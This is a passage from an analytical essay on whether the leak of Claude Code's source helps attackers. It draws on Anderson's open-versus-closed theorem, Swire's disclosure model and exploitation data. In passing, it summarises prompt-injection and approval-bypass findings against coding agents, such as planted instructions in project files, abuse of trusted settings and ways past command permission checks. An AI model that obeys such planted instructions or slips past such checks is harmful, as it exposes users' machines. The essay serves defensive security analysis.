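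The sample is only four products, which differ in much more than whether their code is public. Cursor is the oldest and Gemini CLI the newest. A product with more features has more places for researchers to find flaws, and breaking a widely used one gets them more attention. Researchers who expect to be paid may also look harder at companies that pay. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman earned about $50,000 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor.

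The slides don't show how long the two researchers spent on each product, and unequal time could hide a real benefit of having the source. Suppose the four products were equally flawed and flaws were 1.6 times harder to find without the source, the ratio from Yang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would still have produced their 27 closed reports and 16 open ones if they had spent 2.7 times as long on the closed pair, which is quite possible for products as fashionable as Claude Code and Cursor. If flaws were 5 times harder to find, they would have needed to spend more than eight times as long, which is less plausible.

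Every Claude Code user also had the minified program, so the code was never closed in the way that server-side software is. The comparison is mostly between source that is easy to read and source that takes some work to read, so it is weak evidence about products whose code never leaves the vendor.

How a coding agent works may matter more than whether outsiders can read its code. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates Claude Code as low-to-medium risk because users direct it and see commands before they run. The paper rates Cursor's risk from malicious tool descriptions as medium to high, and says Continue, an open-source assistant, is vulnerable to injections through a project's code, much as Cursor is. By that reasoning, the automatic modes that Friendly Fire exploited should raise the risk of any agent, open or closed.

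Studies that cover several products are also biased toward shared flaws. Researchers look for these because a flaw that affects four or five tools makes a better report than a flaw in one, but shared flaws are the least likely to depend on any vendor's private code. A flaw that somebody could find only by reading Claude Code's source would not appear in TrustFall or Friendly Fire. These studies show that attackers have good options that need no leak, but they can't show how many more a leak would add.

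## Anderson's theorem on open and closed systems

If a leak makes flaws easier to find, it helps attackers, but it also helps the researchers who report flaws and the vendor that repairs them. The second premise of the reconnaissance argument, that more attacks follow, therefore depends partly on whether attackers gain more than defenders. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, proved that under ideal conditions both gain equally. He published the result in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) and restated it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

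Anderson used "open" and "closed" broadly, for systems in which flaws are easier or harder to find and fix. Access to source code is the usual difference, but laws can have a similar effect, for example by banning people from reporting flaws.

### Why the difficulty cancels out

Anderson started from reliability growth models, which engineers use to predict how software improves with testing. Suppose flaw i has a small, fixed chance E_i of showing up in a random test. The chance that it is still undetected after t tests is e^(−E_i·t). A flaw that shows up once in 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of remaining undetected after 1,000 tests, but less than a 1% chance after 5,000.

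The next step is to work out how likely the next test is to hit a remaining flaw. For each flaw, multiply the chance that it is still there by the chance that a test triggers it, then add up the results:

failure rate = Σ E_i · e^(−E_i·t)

(The formula in the main text of Anderson's paper leaves out the first E_i, but the appendix includes it.)

Easy flaws add little to this sum because testers have almost certainly removed them, and very hard flaws add little because the next test is unlikely to trigger them. Most of the total comes from flaws in between, with E_i close to 1/t, each of which adds about 0.37/t. If the flaws vary widely in difficulty, the number of these in-between flaws stays roughly the same throughout testing. The failure rate is then about K/t, where K is a constant that is higher for worse code, so doubling the amount of testing roughly halves the failure rate.

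Now suppose that nobody outside the company has the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This has two effects:

- The next test is λ times less likely to trigger any given flaw, which divides the failure rate by λ.
- The earlier tests were also less effective. They removed only as many flaws as t/λ tests with the source would have, which multiplies the failure rate by λ.

Putting these together gives

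failure rate = (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t

so λ cancels out. An attacker in this model is just another tester, so attackers also succeed at the rate K/t, whether the system is open or closed. The closed system has more flaws left in it, but each is harder to find.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs several conditions:

- The system has many flaws, and they are independent, so finding one doesn't help anyone find another.
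- People find flaws at random. Attackers are no better than defenders at choosing where to look.
- The vendor repairs every flaw as soon as anyone finds it, and the repairs add no new flaws.
- Testing has gone on long enough for K/t to hold, and the system has been open or closed the whole time.
- The open and closed systems started with code of the same quality and have had the same amount of testing.

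Anderson did not claim that real products meet these conditions. He compared his theorem to one showing that, in theory, the common types of auction all raise the same amount of money on average. When European governments auctioned mobile-phone frequencies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. The auction theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter, and Anderson hoped his would do the same for the debate about open source.

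Researchers have questioned whether testing makes software more secure. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, in which case fixing them would hardly reduce the number left. Anderson thought the same data fitted the very slow improvement that the model predicts. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that its flaws do run out. Ozment and Schechter later analysed more data and confirmed this, but found that the decline starts later and is slower than Ozment had first estimated.

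### Extending the model to a sudden leak

Anderson compared systems that had always been open with systems that had always been closed. His theorem doesn't cover a closed system that a leak suddenly opens, but his formulas are easy to extend to that case.

Suppose outsiders have tested a product for 10,000 hours without the source, and λ is 4. Their testing has removed only as many flaws as 2,500 hours with the source would have. Before the leak, they find flaws at a rate of K/10,000 per hour. The leak makes each hour of testing four times as productive, so the rate rises to K/2,500. If they then keep testing with the source and the vendor repairs every flaw they find, the rate returns to K/10,000 after another 7,500 hours.

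| Hours of testing since the leak | Failure rate with the leak | Failure rate without the leak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K/2,500 | K/10,000 | 4.0 |
| 2,500 | K/5,000 | K/12,500 | 2.5 |
| 7,500 | K/10,000 | K/17,500 | 1.75 |
| 30,000 | K/32,500 | K/40,000 | 1.2 |

After 7,500 hours, the product is as secure as it was on the day of the leak, but less secure than it would have been by then without the leak. During those hours, people find about two and a half times as many flaws as they would have otherwise (1.39K instead of 0.56K). If criminals do a tenth of the searching, they will be the first to find about a tenth of the flaws with or without the leak, so the leak gives them more flaws by increasing the total. They would still use a flaw only if the expected revenue were greater than the full cost of the attack.

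The vendor's own staff always had the source, so their testing counts in full. If they had also tested the product for 5,000 hours before the leak, the effective total would be 7,500 hours instead of 2,500. The leak would still make outsiders four times as productive, but their rate would rise from K/30,000 to K/7,500, which is a third of the increase in the first example. Staff testing therefore makes the increase smaller in absolute terms but doesn't change the ratio.

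Anderson expected a vendor's in-house testing to matter little for a large product, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do far more work than a few dozen employees. This reasoning holds less well now that a vendor can run AI agents on its own source code for as many hours as it is willing to pay for.

The size of the jump depends on λ. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software, while the experiments with AI agents implied about 1.6 for attackers who had only the running product. With a λ of 1.6, the failure rate would rise by 60% and return to its earlier level after 3,750 hours. The rise should be smaller for Claude Code, because its users already had the minified program.

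How many days the recovery takes depends on how many people or machines are searching. Ten people working 40-hour weeks would take about 19 weeks to do 7,500 hours of testing, while 100 AI agents running day and night would take about three days. But the agents' testing may be less effective per hour, because a hundred copies of the same model might behave more like one tester than a hundred different people. Anderson notes that a program can seem reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, then quickly show several bugs when someone else tries it.

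If repairs hardly reduce the number of flaws, as Rescorla worries, the failure rate would stay four times as high for as long as the leaked code remained in use.

### Where attackers and defenders stop being equal

Anderson lists more than a dozen ways real systems differ from the ideal. Five of them matter most for an AI tool that changes every few days.

**Transients.** The formula K/t describes the long run, but attackers can also benefit from temporary advantages. Anderson's example is a researcher who publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can quickly look through the Linux source to see whether the attack applies there, but checking Windows takes much longer. Similarly, if someone published a new trick for hiding shell commands, a person with Claude Code's leaked source could check almost immediately whether it gets past the permission checks. This advantage shrinks as the leaked version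 goes out of date.

Anderson's theorem assumes that bugs are fixed immediately, which is rare. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Attackers can now exploit a flaw quickly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to target newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and broke into the first real system in under four hours.

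Coding agents have an advantage here if they update automatically, as Claude Code does. Anthropic fixed the flaw Chester found within a week of the report, while Google took four weeks to fix the one in Gemini CLI. Vendors leave some flaws unfixed because they consider the behaviour intended, as Anthropic did with TrustFall. Making such a flaw easier to find helps attackers and does almost nothing for defenders beyond warning users.

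A repair may also be incomplete. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI models on attacking and repairing software in five non-public environments. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. After a repair had stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 further tests (about 18%), though these tests were not independent.

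AI can also find flaws faster than people can fix them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the limit on defence is shifting from finding flaws to repairing them. Cosandal and colleagues model this as a queue in which defenders must discover a flaw and then wait for a patch, while the number of attackers targeting it grows. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if both discovery and patching are faster than the growth in attackers.

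In the paper's numerical example, giving both sides the same boost from AI pushes the system past this limit. This can happen partly because the growth rate of attackers is their arrival rate minus their departure rate, so doubling arrivals can more than double growth and outweigh a doubling in the speed of discovery. The infinite average comes from rare flaws that stay open for a very long time while attackers keep multiplying. In the paper's other model, where attackers gradually lose interest, their numbers can't grow without limit.

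Most products never reach Anderson's long run because developers keep adding flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models hidden flaws as a pool that new code keeps refilling. Suppose developers add ten flaws a month and searchers find 5% of the hidden flaws each month. The pool settles at 200 flaws, and searchers find ten a month. If publishing the source makes searching four times as productive, they find about 40 in the first month. As the pool shrinks to 50, they go back to finding ten a month, because in the long run searchers can't find flaws faster than developers add them.

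This resembles Anderson's result, since the ease of finding flaws changes the number that are hidden but not the number that people eventually find each month. During the transition, however, somebody has to fix 150 extra flaws before attackers use them. In Faghani's simulations, the backlog and the damage from attacks grow as discovery speeds up, although he chose the settings himself rather than taking them from a real company.

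Unlike permanent publication, a leak covers only one version. Code that Anthropic wrote after 31 March wasn't exposed, so frequent updates limit how long the leak is useful. But they also bring new flaws, as happened with Claude Code's PowerShell tool. According to Anderson, having the source is a real advantage because it helps identify recently added code, where experienced testers know most bugs are. Attackers could get this advantage from a leak by comparing the exposed version with later ones, though the later ones would be harder to read.

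**Correlated flaws.** If flaws resemble each other, finding one helps people find more. For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine PINs with specialised processors that few outsiders paid attention to. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson writes that the technology became "largely ineffective". A coding agent's command checks could fail in the same way. RyotaK found eight ways past Claude Code's approval step, most of them through similar gaps, and people found flaws in the handling of one text-editing command three times.

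Leaked source makes such patterns easier to spot, but they can also help the vendor, which may be able to remove a whole group of flaws with one change.

People who want to break a system tend to be much better at finding its flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. Anderson describes how Sky TV scrambled the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the scrambling. A famous leak may similarly attract more people to look for flaws. Whether this makes the product safer depends on how many of them report what they find.

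Anderson also takes a case from his earlier work in which easier searching favours attackers even if everyone is equally skilled. In it, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the one that the attacker uses. If a leak makes searching four times as productive, the attacker needs only 250 hours, while the defender's chance rises to 0.4%. The gains to attacker and defender don't cancel here because testing has barely reduced the supply of flaws.

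### Who chooses to search closed systems

Anderson's model treats the amount of searching as fixed, but people decide where to search. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to argue that secrecy deters honest researchers rather than criminals. Suppose an honest researcher expects a $2,000 reward for finding a flaw and a criminal expects to make $20,000 from it. If searching without the source code costs $5,000, only the criminal will search. If having the source code cuts the cost to $1,000, both will search, and the honest researcher may find the flaw first.

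They prove that, with enough searchers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. On this view, a leak could reduce the share of flaws that criminals find first, whereas in Anderson's model that share stays the same.

The result applies only partly to leaks. Park and Park define openness to include offering rewards and promising not to sue honest researchers, while a leak only makes the code readable. Some researchers may avoid leaked code for fear of legal trouble, which criminals are less likely to worry about. The proof also requires that examining an open system costs nothing for at least some honest researchers. Park and Park believe the conclusion usually holds without this condition, but their main theorem doesn't cover that case. They leave out what happens after someone finds a flaw, including how long the repair takes.

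### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, asked why soldiers believe that "loose lips sink ships" while many programmers believe there is no security through obscurity. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

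| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Much of the disagreement about the Claude Code leak is over where it belongs in this table. Savchenko thought attackers could already read the program, which would put the leak in the top row. Zhou thought the leak helped attackers a lot, which would put it in the bottom row. How much the leak helped defenders is a separate question. Adversa AI reported a flaw within two days, but only Anthropic could fix the official product.

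In an early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones to explain when secrecy works. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well stop the first intruder, but later intruders will walk around it if they have learned where it is. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other.

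Mass-market software does badly on all three counts. If a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, an attacker with many copies can try each route and then publish the one that works. Swire suggested making a repeated attack more like a first one by changing the defences often and giving users slightly different versions of the software. He also made an exception for surveillance, because intruders can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

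Swire's distinction fits coding agents well. An attacker can test the harness on their own computer as often as they like, so hiding its rules gives little protection. But the vendor can watch for suspicious use on its servers and change its monitoring without telling anyone. A leak of the harness reveals little about this monitoring. Frequent updates also change some of the defences between attacks, but if an update leaves the permission check unchanged, attackers can still use what they learned from earlier attacks on it.

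Dave Aitel (2004), a security researcher, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". Researchers usually look for flaws in a copy that they fully control and can reset. They may try thousands of inputs without touching a victim's computer, so the number of attacks on real targets is a poor measure of what they know. Swire had pointed out earlier in the exchange that attackers don't always have continuous access to the software, for example when it runs on someone else's system. Aitel accepted that this happens with web applications but considered them a rare exception. A coding agent involves both situations, because the harness runs on the user's computer but the model runs on the vendor's.

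Estimating how much attackers learn is also difficult. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate.

Some evidence supports the part of the model about attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. But this is weak evidence about leaks, because attackers who have only the source code still need to find a flaw.

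Swire's model may also fit the AI parts of these products less well than it fits the ordinary software. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that people can't assume the same for AI research, partly because a good defence may not exist. Anthropic can correct a faulty permission check in a few days, but no vendor has a comparable fix for a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in a file.

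### Hoepman and Jacobs on the short and long run

Opening a product's source increases risk at first, but Hoepman and Jacobs expect the riskier period to be short and the product to end up more secure than if it had stayed closed. Under Anderson's theorem, openness makes no difference in the long run, because the theorem assumes that it doesn't change the quality of the code or the speed of repair. Hoepman and Jacobs think openness improves both.

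Hoepman and Jacobs argue that programmers write more carefully when others will read their code, because sloppy work would damage their reputation. Users can also find and fix bugs without waiting for the vendor, then share the fixes. They cite evidence that patches for open source software come out almost twice as fast as patches for closed software. They also think a closed product only appears safer, because attackers gradually learn its weaknesses anyway and its code may leak, as happened with Diebold's voting machines. Researchers who read that code found serious flaws that voters and election officials had no way to check for.

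Hoepman and Jacobs discuss the usual objections to publishing source code, which are that attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all, and that publication doesn't guarantee competent review. They answer the first by saying that secrecy hurts defenders more, since a determined attacker can find flaws without the source but users can't repair them without it. They don't directly answer the second, though they point out that users of open source software can hire reviewers of their choice. They call their claim that the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term danger a "conviction", and they don't measure either one.

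Even if open source has the benefits claimed for it, a leak doesn't provide most of them. Anthropic's programmers wrote the leaked code expecting it to stay private, so the prospect of outside readers can't have made them more careful. Users had no permission to publish fixed versions, and Anthropic's switch to a compiled program made later versions harder for outsiders to review.

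## Exploitation records for open and closed software

Anderson's theorem is that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, but no real product meets those conditions. Records of past flaws and attacks give some idea of how far real products depart from them. Databases of published flaws show how often people find flaws and whether vendors fix them, and logs from security products show which flaws attackers use.

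### Published flaws and patches

*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open source packages with nine closed ones. All were widely used, and Schryen chose products that do similar jobs, such as browsers and web servers. For each package, he took the flaws published since its release from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and searched by hand for patches. The results were mixed, as three of his pairs show.

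| Product | Source | Average days between published flaws | Flaws without a patch by February 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 13 | 66% |
| Firefox 2 | Open | 5 | 20% |
| IIS 5 (web server) | Closed | 41 | 48% |
| Apache 2 (web server) | Open | 41 | 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 19 | 4% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 63 | 21% |

People published flaws in Firefox more than twice as often as in Internet Explorer, but Firefox's developers fixed a much larger share of them. People published flaws in open-source office software less often than in closed office software, but the open-source developers fixed a smaller share.

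Flaws in the closed packages looked somewhat more serious. The median share of highly severe flaws was 46% for closed packages and 30% for open ones. If openness made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so Schryen did not count it as significant. With only 17 packages, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance, so his results don't show that the two groups are equal.

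The median share of flaws without a patch was 30% for closed packages and 18% for open ones. Schryen reports no significance test for this gap. The closed packages varied widely, and Microsoft alone accounts for both the best and the worst figures in the table. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy affects patching more than the openness of its code does.

Schryen warns against ranking products' security by the number of days between disclosed flaws, because people disclose more flaws in large and popular programs and he had no reliable figures to adjust for this. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied how long it took people to disclose the first few flaws in new versions of open and closed products. It also found that factors outside the software mattered much more than the software itself.

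Anderson's theorem predicts similar rates for open and closed software in the long run, whether flaws are 1.6 times or 5 times harder to find without the source. Schryen's results are therefore not evidence that source code doesn't help people find flaws.

### Whether flaws run out

A leak can make a product safer in the long run only if honest researchers find and help fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have found. Rescorla and his critics Ozment and Schechter disagree about whether this happens.

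Rescorla examined two closed operating systems (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). If their flaws were running out, people should have found fewer each quarter, but none of the four showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999. The samples were small (39 to 111 flaws per system), so he could have missed a slow decline.

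In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter responded to Rescorla by dating flaws more carefully. The database Rescorla used often left out older versions that a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's change history to find when each of 140 flaws entered the code. Of these, 87 were already there when the study began in 1998. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. In the best-fitting model, the expected rate of these reports fell from one every 20 days to one every 42 days, and people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end.

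Half of the original flaws that people reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began, which is slow progress for OpenBSD, a project known for its attention to security. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly for that reputation, reasoning that if flaws didn't run out there, they probably wouldn't elsewhere. The decline they found may therefore be faster than in an ordinary product.

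They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so a fall in reports could mean that few flaws remained or that people had lost interest in searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Such counts may therefore partly measure how many people are working on security.

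Later studies support both sides. Schryen found that flaws accumulated at a roughly constant rate in 12 of his 17 packages, as Rescorla would expect. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Both results could be right if flaws run out slowly, because Schryen had only a few years of data for most packages, and a slow decline is hard to tell from a constant rate over so short a period. Claude Code changes every few days, so Anthropic may replace much of the leaked code before anyone has found many of its flaws.

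#### Whether criminals would find the same flaws

Rescorla also questioned whether an honest finder should report a flaw at all. When a vendor publishes a fix, criminals learn about the flaw and can attack people who haven't updated. If nobody else would have found it, all of that damage comes from the disclosure. If criminals would have found it, disclosure prevents the damage they would have done in secret. In his model, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

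p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the chance that criminals would have found the flaw themselves. If secret attacks would cost victims $1 million and attacks after publication would cost $4 million, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla thought that p, the probability that someone else will rediscover a flaw, was usually very low, but he accepted in a 2004 mailing-list discussion that researchers had not studied the question enough. Ozment (2005) then argued that rediscovery is not so rare, using records of flaws that more than one person had found.

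Ozment's argument seems to fit coding agents better than Rescorla's, since one weakness in Gemini CLI was discovered repeatedly. Automatic updates also reduce the damage after publication. If that damage fell from $4 million to $500,000 in the example, disclosure would be worthwhile whenever p was above 33%. So when a leak helps honest researchers find more flaws in a product like this, their reports are more likely to do good than reports on the operating systems Rescorla studied.

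### Attacks on flaws that are already public

The strongest statistical support for the reconnaissance argument comes from Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, who counted attacks instead of flaws. His 2010 study, described in LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, used about 400 million alerts collected over two years from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. The alerts came from intrusion detection systems, which check network traffic for signatures, or patterns that match known attacks. Ransbotham linked the alerts to published flaws and classified the affected products as open or closed.

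Attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open source products than in closed source ones. They began about three days sooner, made more attempts, and achieved a penetration rate (the spread of attacks among the firms) roughly 50% higher. The alerts come from attacks on real organisations by people acting for their own reasons, which is evidence that laboratory experiments can't provide.

However, every flaw in the study had already been found and made public, so attackers only had to write an exploit. Open source makes this easier because an attacker can read the patch to see which lines were wrong, and the rest of the source to see how malicious input could reach them. Open source projects also often publish a fix in their code before they announce the flaw. Ransbotham gives much the same explanation in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*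 He adds that public code may also help reviewers find flaws before release.

This advantage lowers D, the cost of writing the exploit, in the decision rule for when an attack pays. It doesn't lower R, the cost of finding the flaw, which people at security firms said had collapsed after the Claude Code leak. The leak also gave attackers less help with patches than open source does. They had the source of version 2.1.88, but later fixes arrived in minified or compiled form, so they had to work out which part of the old source each fix had changed.

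The study also found that attackers exploited a flaw sooner and more widely when a signature for detecting attacks on it was available. Ransbotham suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signature to the flaw. This would fit the BountyBench experiment, in which AI agents did far better with a report of a flaw than with source code alone. But intrusion detection systems record an attack more reliably once they have a signature for it, so better detection could explain part of the increase that the study found.

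#### Objections to Ransbotham's study

Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, argued that the data could not support these conclusions. A single heavily exploited flaw in WordPress, an open source program for running websites, might skew the overall result. The study also left out zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a fix. Alerts from intrusion detection systems may also misrepresent what attackers do.

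His best objection is that vendors release patches on different schedules. Microsoft fixes many flaws at once on a fixed day each month, while open source projects usually release each fix when it is ready. An attacker needs only one exploit to break into computers that lack Microsoft's latest update, even if that update fixed ten flaws. If an open source project fixes ten flaws on ten different days, the attacker may find it worth writing three exploits. Attackers would then have exploited 30% of the open source flaws but only 10% of Microsoft's, even though reading the source had made no difference.

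Aitel expected a better analysis to contradict Ransbotham's result, but he didn't carry one out. The objection about patches could explain why attackers exploited a larger share of open source flaws, but it doesn't explain as well why they started three days sooner. We would expect an earlier start if source code made exploits quicker to write.

In an interview for LinuxInsider's *When It Comes to Security, Openness Isn't Always a Virtue*, Ransbotham said that the benefits of transparency "far outweigh this cost", referring to the help it gives attackers. He didn't conclude that vendors should hide their code, but he thought users of open source software should be especially quick to respond once a flaw becomes public.

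#### Why Schryen and Ransbotham can both be right

Schryen counted published and patched flaws, while Ransbotham counted attempts to exploit them. Suppose an open product and a closed product each have 100 published flaws of similar severity, and attackers exploit 15 of the open product's flaws and 10 of the closed product's. Schryen's method would show no difference, while Ransbotham's would show that the open product's flaws were 50% more likely to be exploited.

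A similar number of published flaws therefore doesn't guarantee a similar number of attacks. A higher attack rate also doesn't mean that attackers found the flaws by reading the source, because they could have learned of every flaw in Ransbotham's data from a public announcement.

### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws available to them. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analysed 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's products recorded between July 2009 and December 2012. These attacks involved just 374 flaws in Windows, browsers, browser plug-ins and office software. In most of these categories, under 10% of the exploited flaws accounted for over 90% of the attacks. For Windows, the top 5% (about four flaws) accounted for 91% of some 47 million attacks.

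Plug-ins such as Flash Player and Java were an exception, as the top 10% of their flaws accounted for only 31% of attacks. Allodi suggests that people rarely updated software that runs in the background, so attackers could keep using many of its old flaws.

The data come mostly from home users and cover attacks on anyone who happened to be vulnerable. A spy agency's attack on one company would be hard to notice among millions of other attacks.

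#### How long attackers wait

The work-averse attacker in the model by Allodi and colleagues already has exploits that work and has to decide when to pay for another. With some of the symbols renamed, the best time to add it is

T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(δ + μ))

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each infected machine, and M is the number of extra machines the exploit can reach. Users patch their machines at rate μ, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and less time if it reaches many new machines.

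For a second flaw in the same version of a program, M is zero and the formula becomes T = ln(C/r)/δ. Because of the logarithm, even a large fall in cost shortens the wait only a little. If an exploit costs 1,000 times what one machine earns, halving its cost shortens the wait by about 10%. In the earlier example of a $15,000 attack, exposed code cut the combined cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit from $10,000 to $6,000. If C is that combined cost, the wait would be about 7% shorter.

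Symantec's records from more than a million computers fit the prediction of long waits. For about 800 days after an attack on a computer, the next attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one.

The main exception also supports the model. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, but one exploit was nearly a copy of the other, so adding it took almost no extra work. Flaws in coding agents can also be very similar, so attackers might add several exploits for the same version of an agent.

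Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as that few people can write reliable exploits and those people don't have time to write more, but they think this is less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their basic regression also explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines each attack reached, so much of what attackers do has other causes.

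#### What reuse means for a leak

If most attackers reuse old exploits, making new flaws easier to find doesn't directly help them, because they aren't looking for any. Allodi and colleagues describe mass attackers as taking exploits from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them. A leak would help these attackers mainly through the few people who supply the pool. A supplier can find a flaw once and sell the exploit many times, but customers have little reason to buy a new exploit while their old ones still work.

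This may also explain why publicizing flaws doesn't always lead to more attacks. Allodi and colleagues cite work by Mitra and Ransbotham as evidence that even badly timed disclosures don't seem to increase the volume of attacks.

Coding agents differ from the software in Symantec's data because many of them update automatically. An exploit for a flaw that Anthropic has fixed may stop working on most computers within days. Attackers would then have to replace it much sooner, so they would benefit more if new flaws were easier to find. But they also have methods that vendors have declined to fix, such as the abuse of trusted project settings that Adversa AI called TrustFall. Updates don't stop these methods, so a work-averse attacker would probably try them before searching for anything new.

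The model doesn't cover groups that choose a few valuable targets. These groups study each target closely and can pay for zero-days. They would gain the most from reading a vendor's private code. Allodi and colleagues note that such groups account for only a small share of attacks, but one attack can do great damage.

### How quickly attackers act now

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting new flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures.

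| Period | Average time from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch came out. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) calls the latest figure a mean, and a few long-exploited zero-days can pull a mean down a lot. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after their patches and one flaw 160 days before its patch, the mean would be −7 days.

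The average also includes only flaws that attackers exploited. It doesn't show what share of all flaws they exploit, so it is compatible with Allodi's finding that they leave most flaws unexploited.

AI can't be the main cause of this change. Most of the fall, from 63 days to five, had happened by 2023, and in tests Fang and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 was still the only model that could exploit known flaws. AI may have contributed to the further fall since then, but greater use of zero-days has too. Security Boulevard's *Mean time to exploit has gone negative* (2026) cites a 42% rise in zero-days exploited before disclosure, reported by the security company CrowdStrike.

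Zero-days have become more common, so finding new flaws matters more now than it did in Ransbotham's data. An attacker who strikes before disclosure can't learn about the flaw from a patch and has to find it or get it from someone who did. Easier reconnaissance should help attackers find flaws, as the people who warned about the Claude Code leak argued.

But attackers have found zero-days in closed software too. SecurityWeek reports that the three flaws Mandiant most often saw attackers use to break in during 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle's E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, none of which is open source. All three flaws were zero-days (AlgeriaTech, 2026). Large organisations run important parts of their business on these products, so a working exploit can be worth a lot, and attackers were evidently willing to do without public source code. They might have found more flaws with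 it, but a list of three can't show whether they would have.

Many intrusions don't involve a software flaw. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations. Exploits were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by voice phishing (tricking people over the phone), at 17%.

#### Whether AI has weakened the older pattern

Allodi and colleagues note that if new exploits cost nothing, their model would again allow the "all-powerful" attacker of older theories, who can use any flaw at any time. AI has already made exploits for some public flaws cheap to develop, as in BountyBench, and quick to develop, as in the PaperCut campaign.

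Defenders haven't sped up to match. According to the figures xm4ch1ne collects, organisations still take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair serious flaws. An attacker who can build an exploit within hours of a flaw's announcement therefore has weeks to use it.

It is no longer safe to assume that attackers will be slow to adopt new exploits, at least for valuable systems connected to the internet. It is less certain that they now exploit a much larger share of flaws. Allodi's data end in 2012, and Mandiant's come from organisations that called in investigators, which are not typical victims. Even when exploits take little effort to produce, attackers still have to reach victims and turn access into money. If AI has made mass attackers less selective, attacks in newer records should be spread across many more flaws than the handful that dominated Symantec's data.

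## The Windows 2000 leak and the theft of F5's source code

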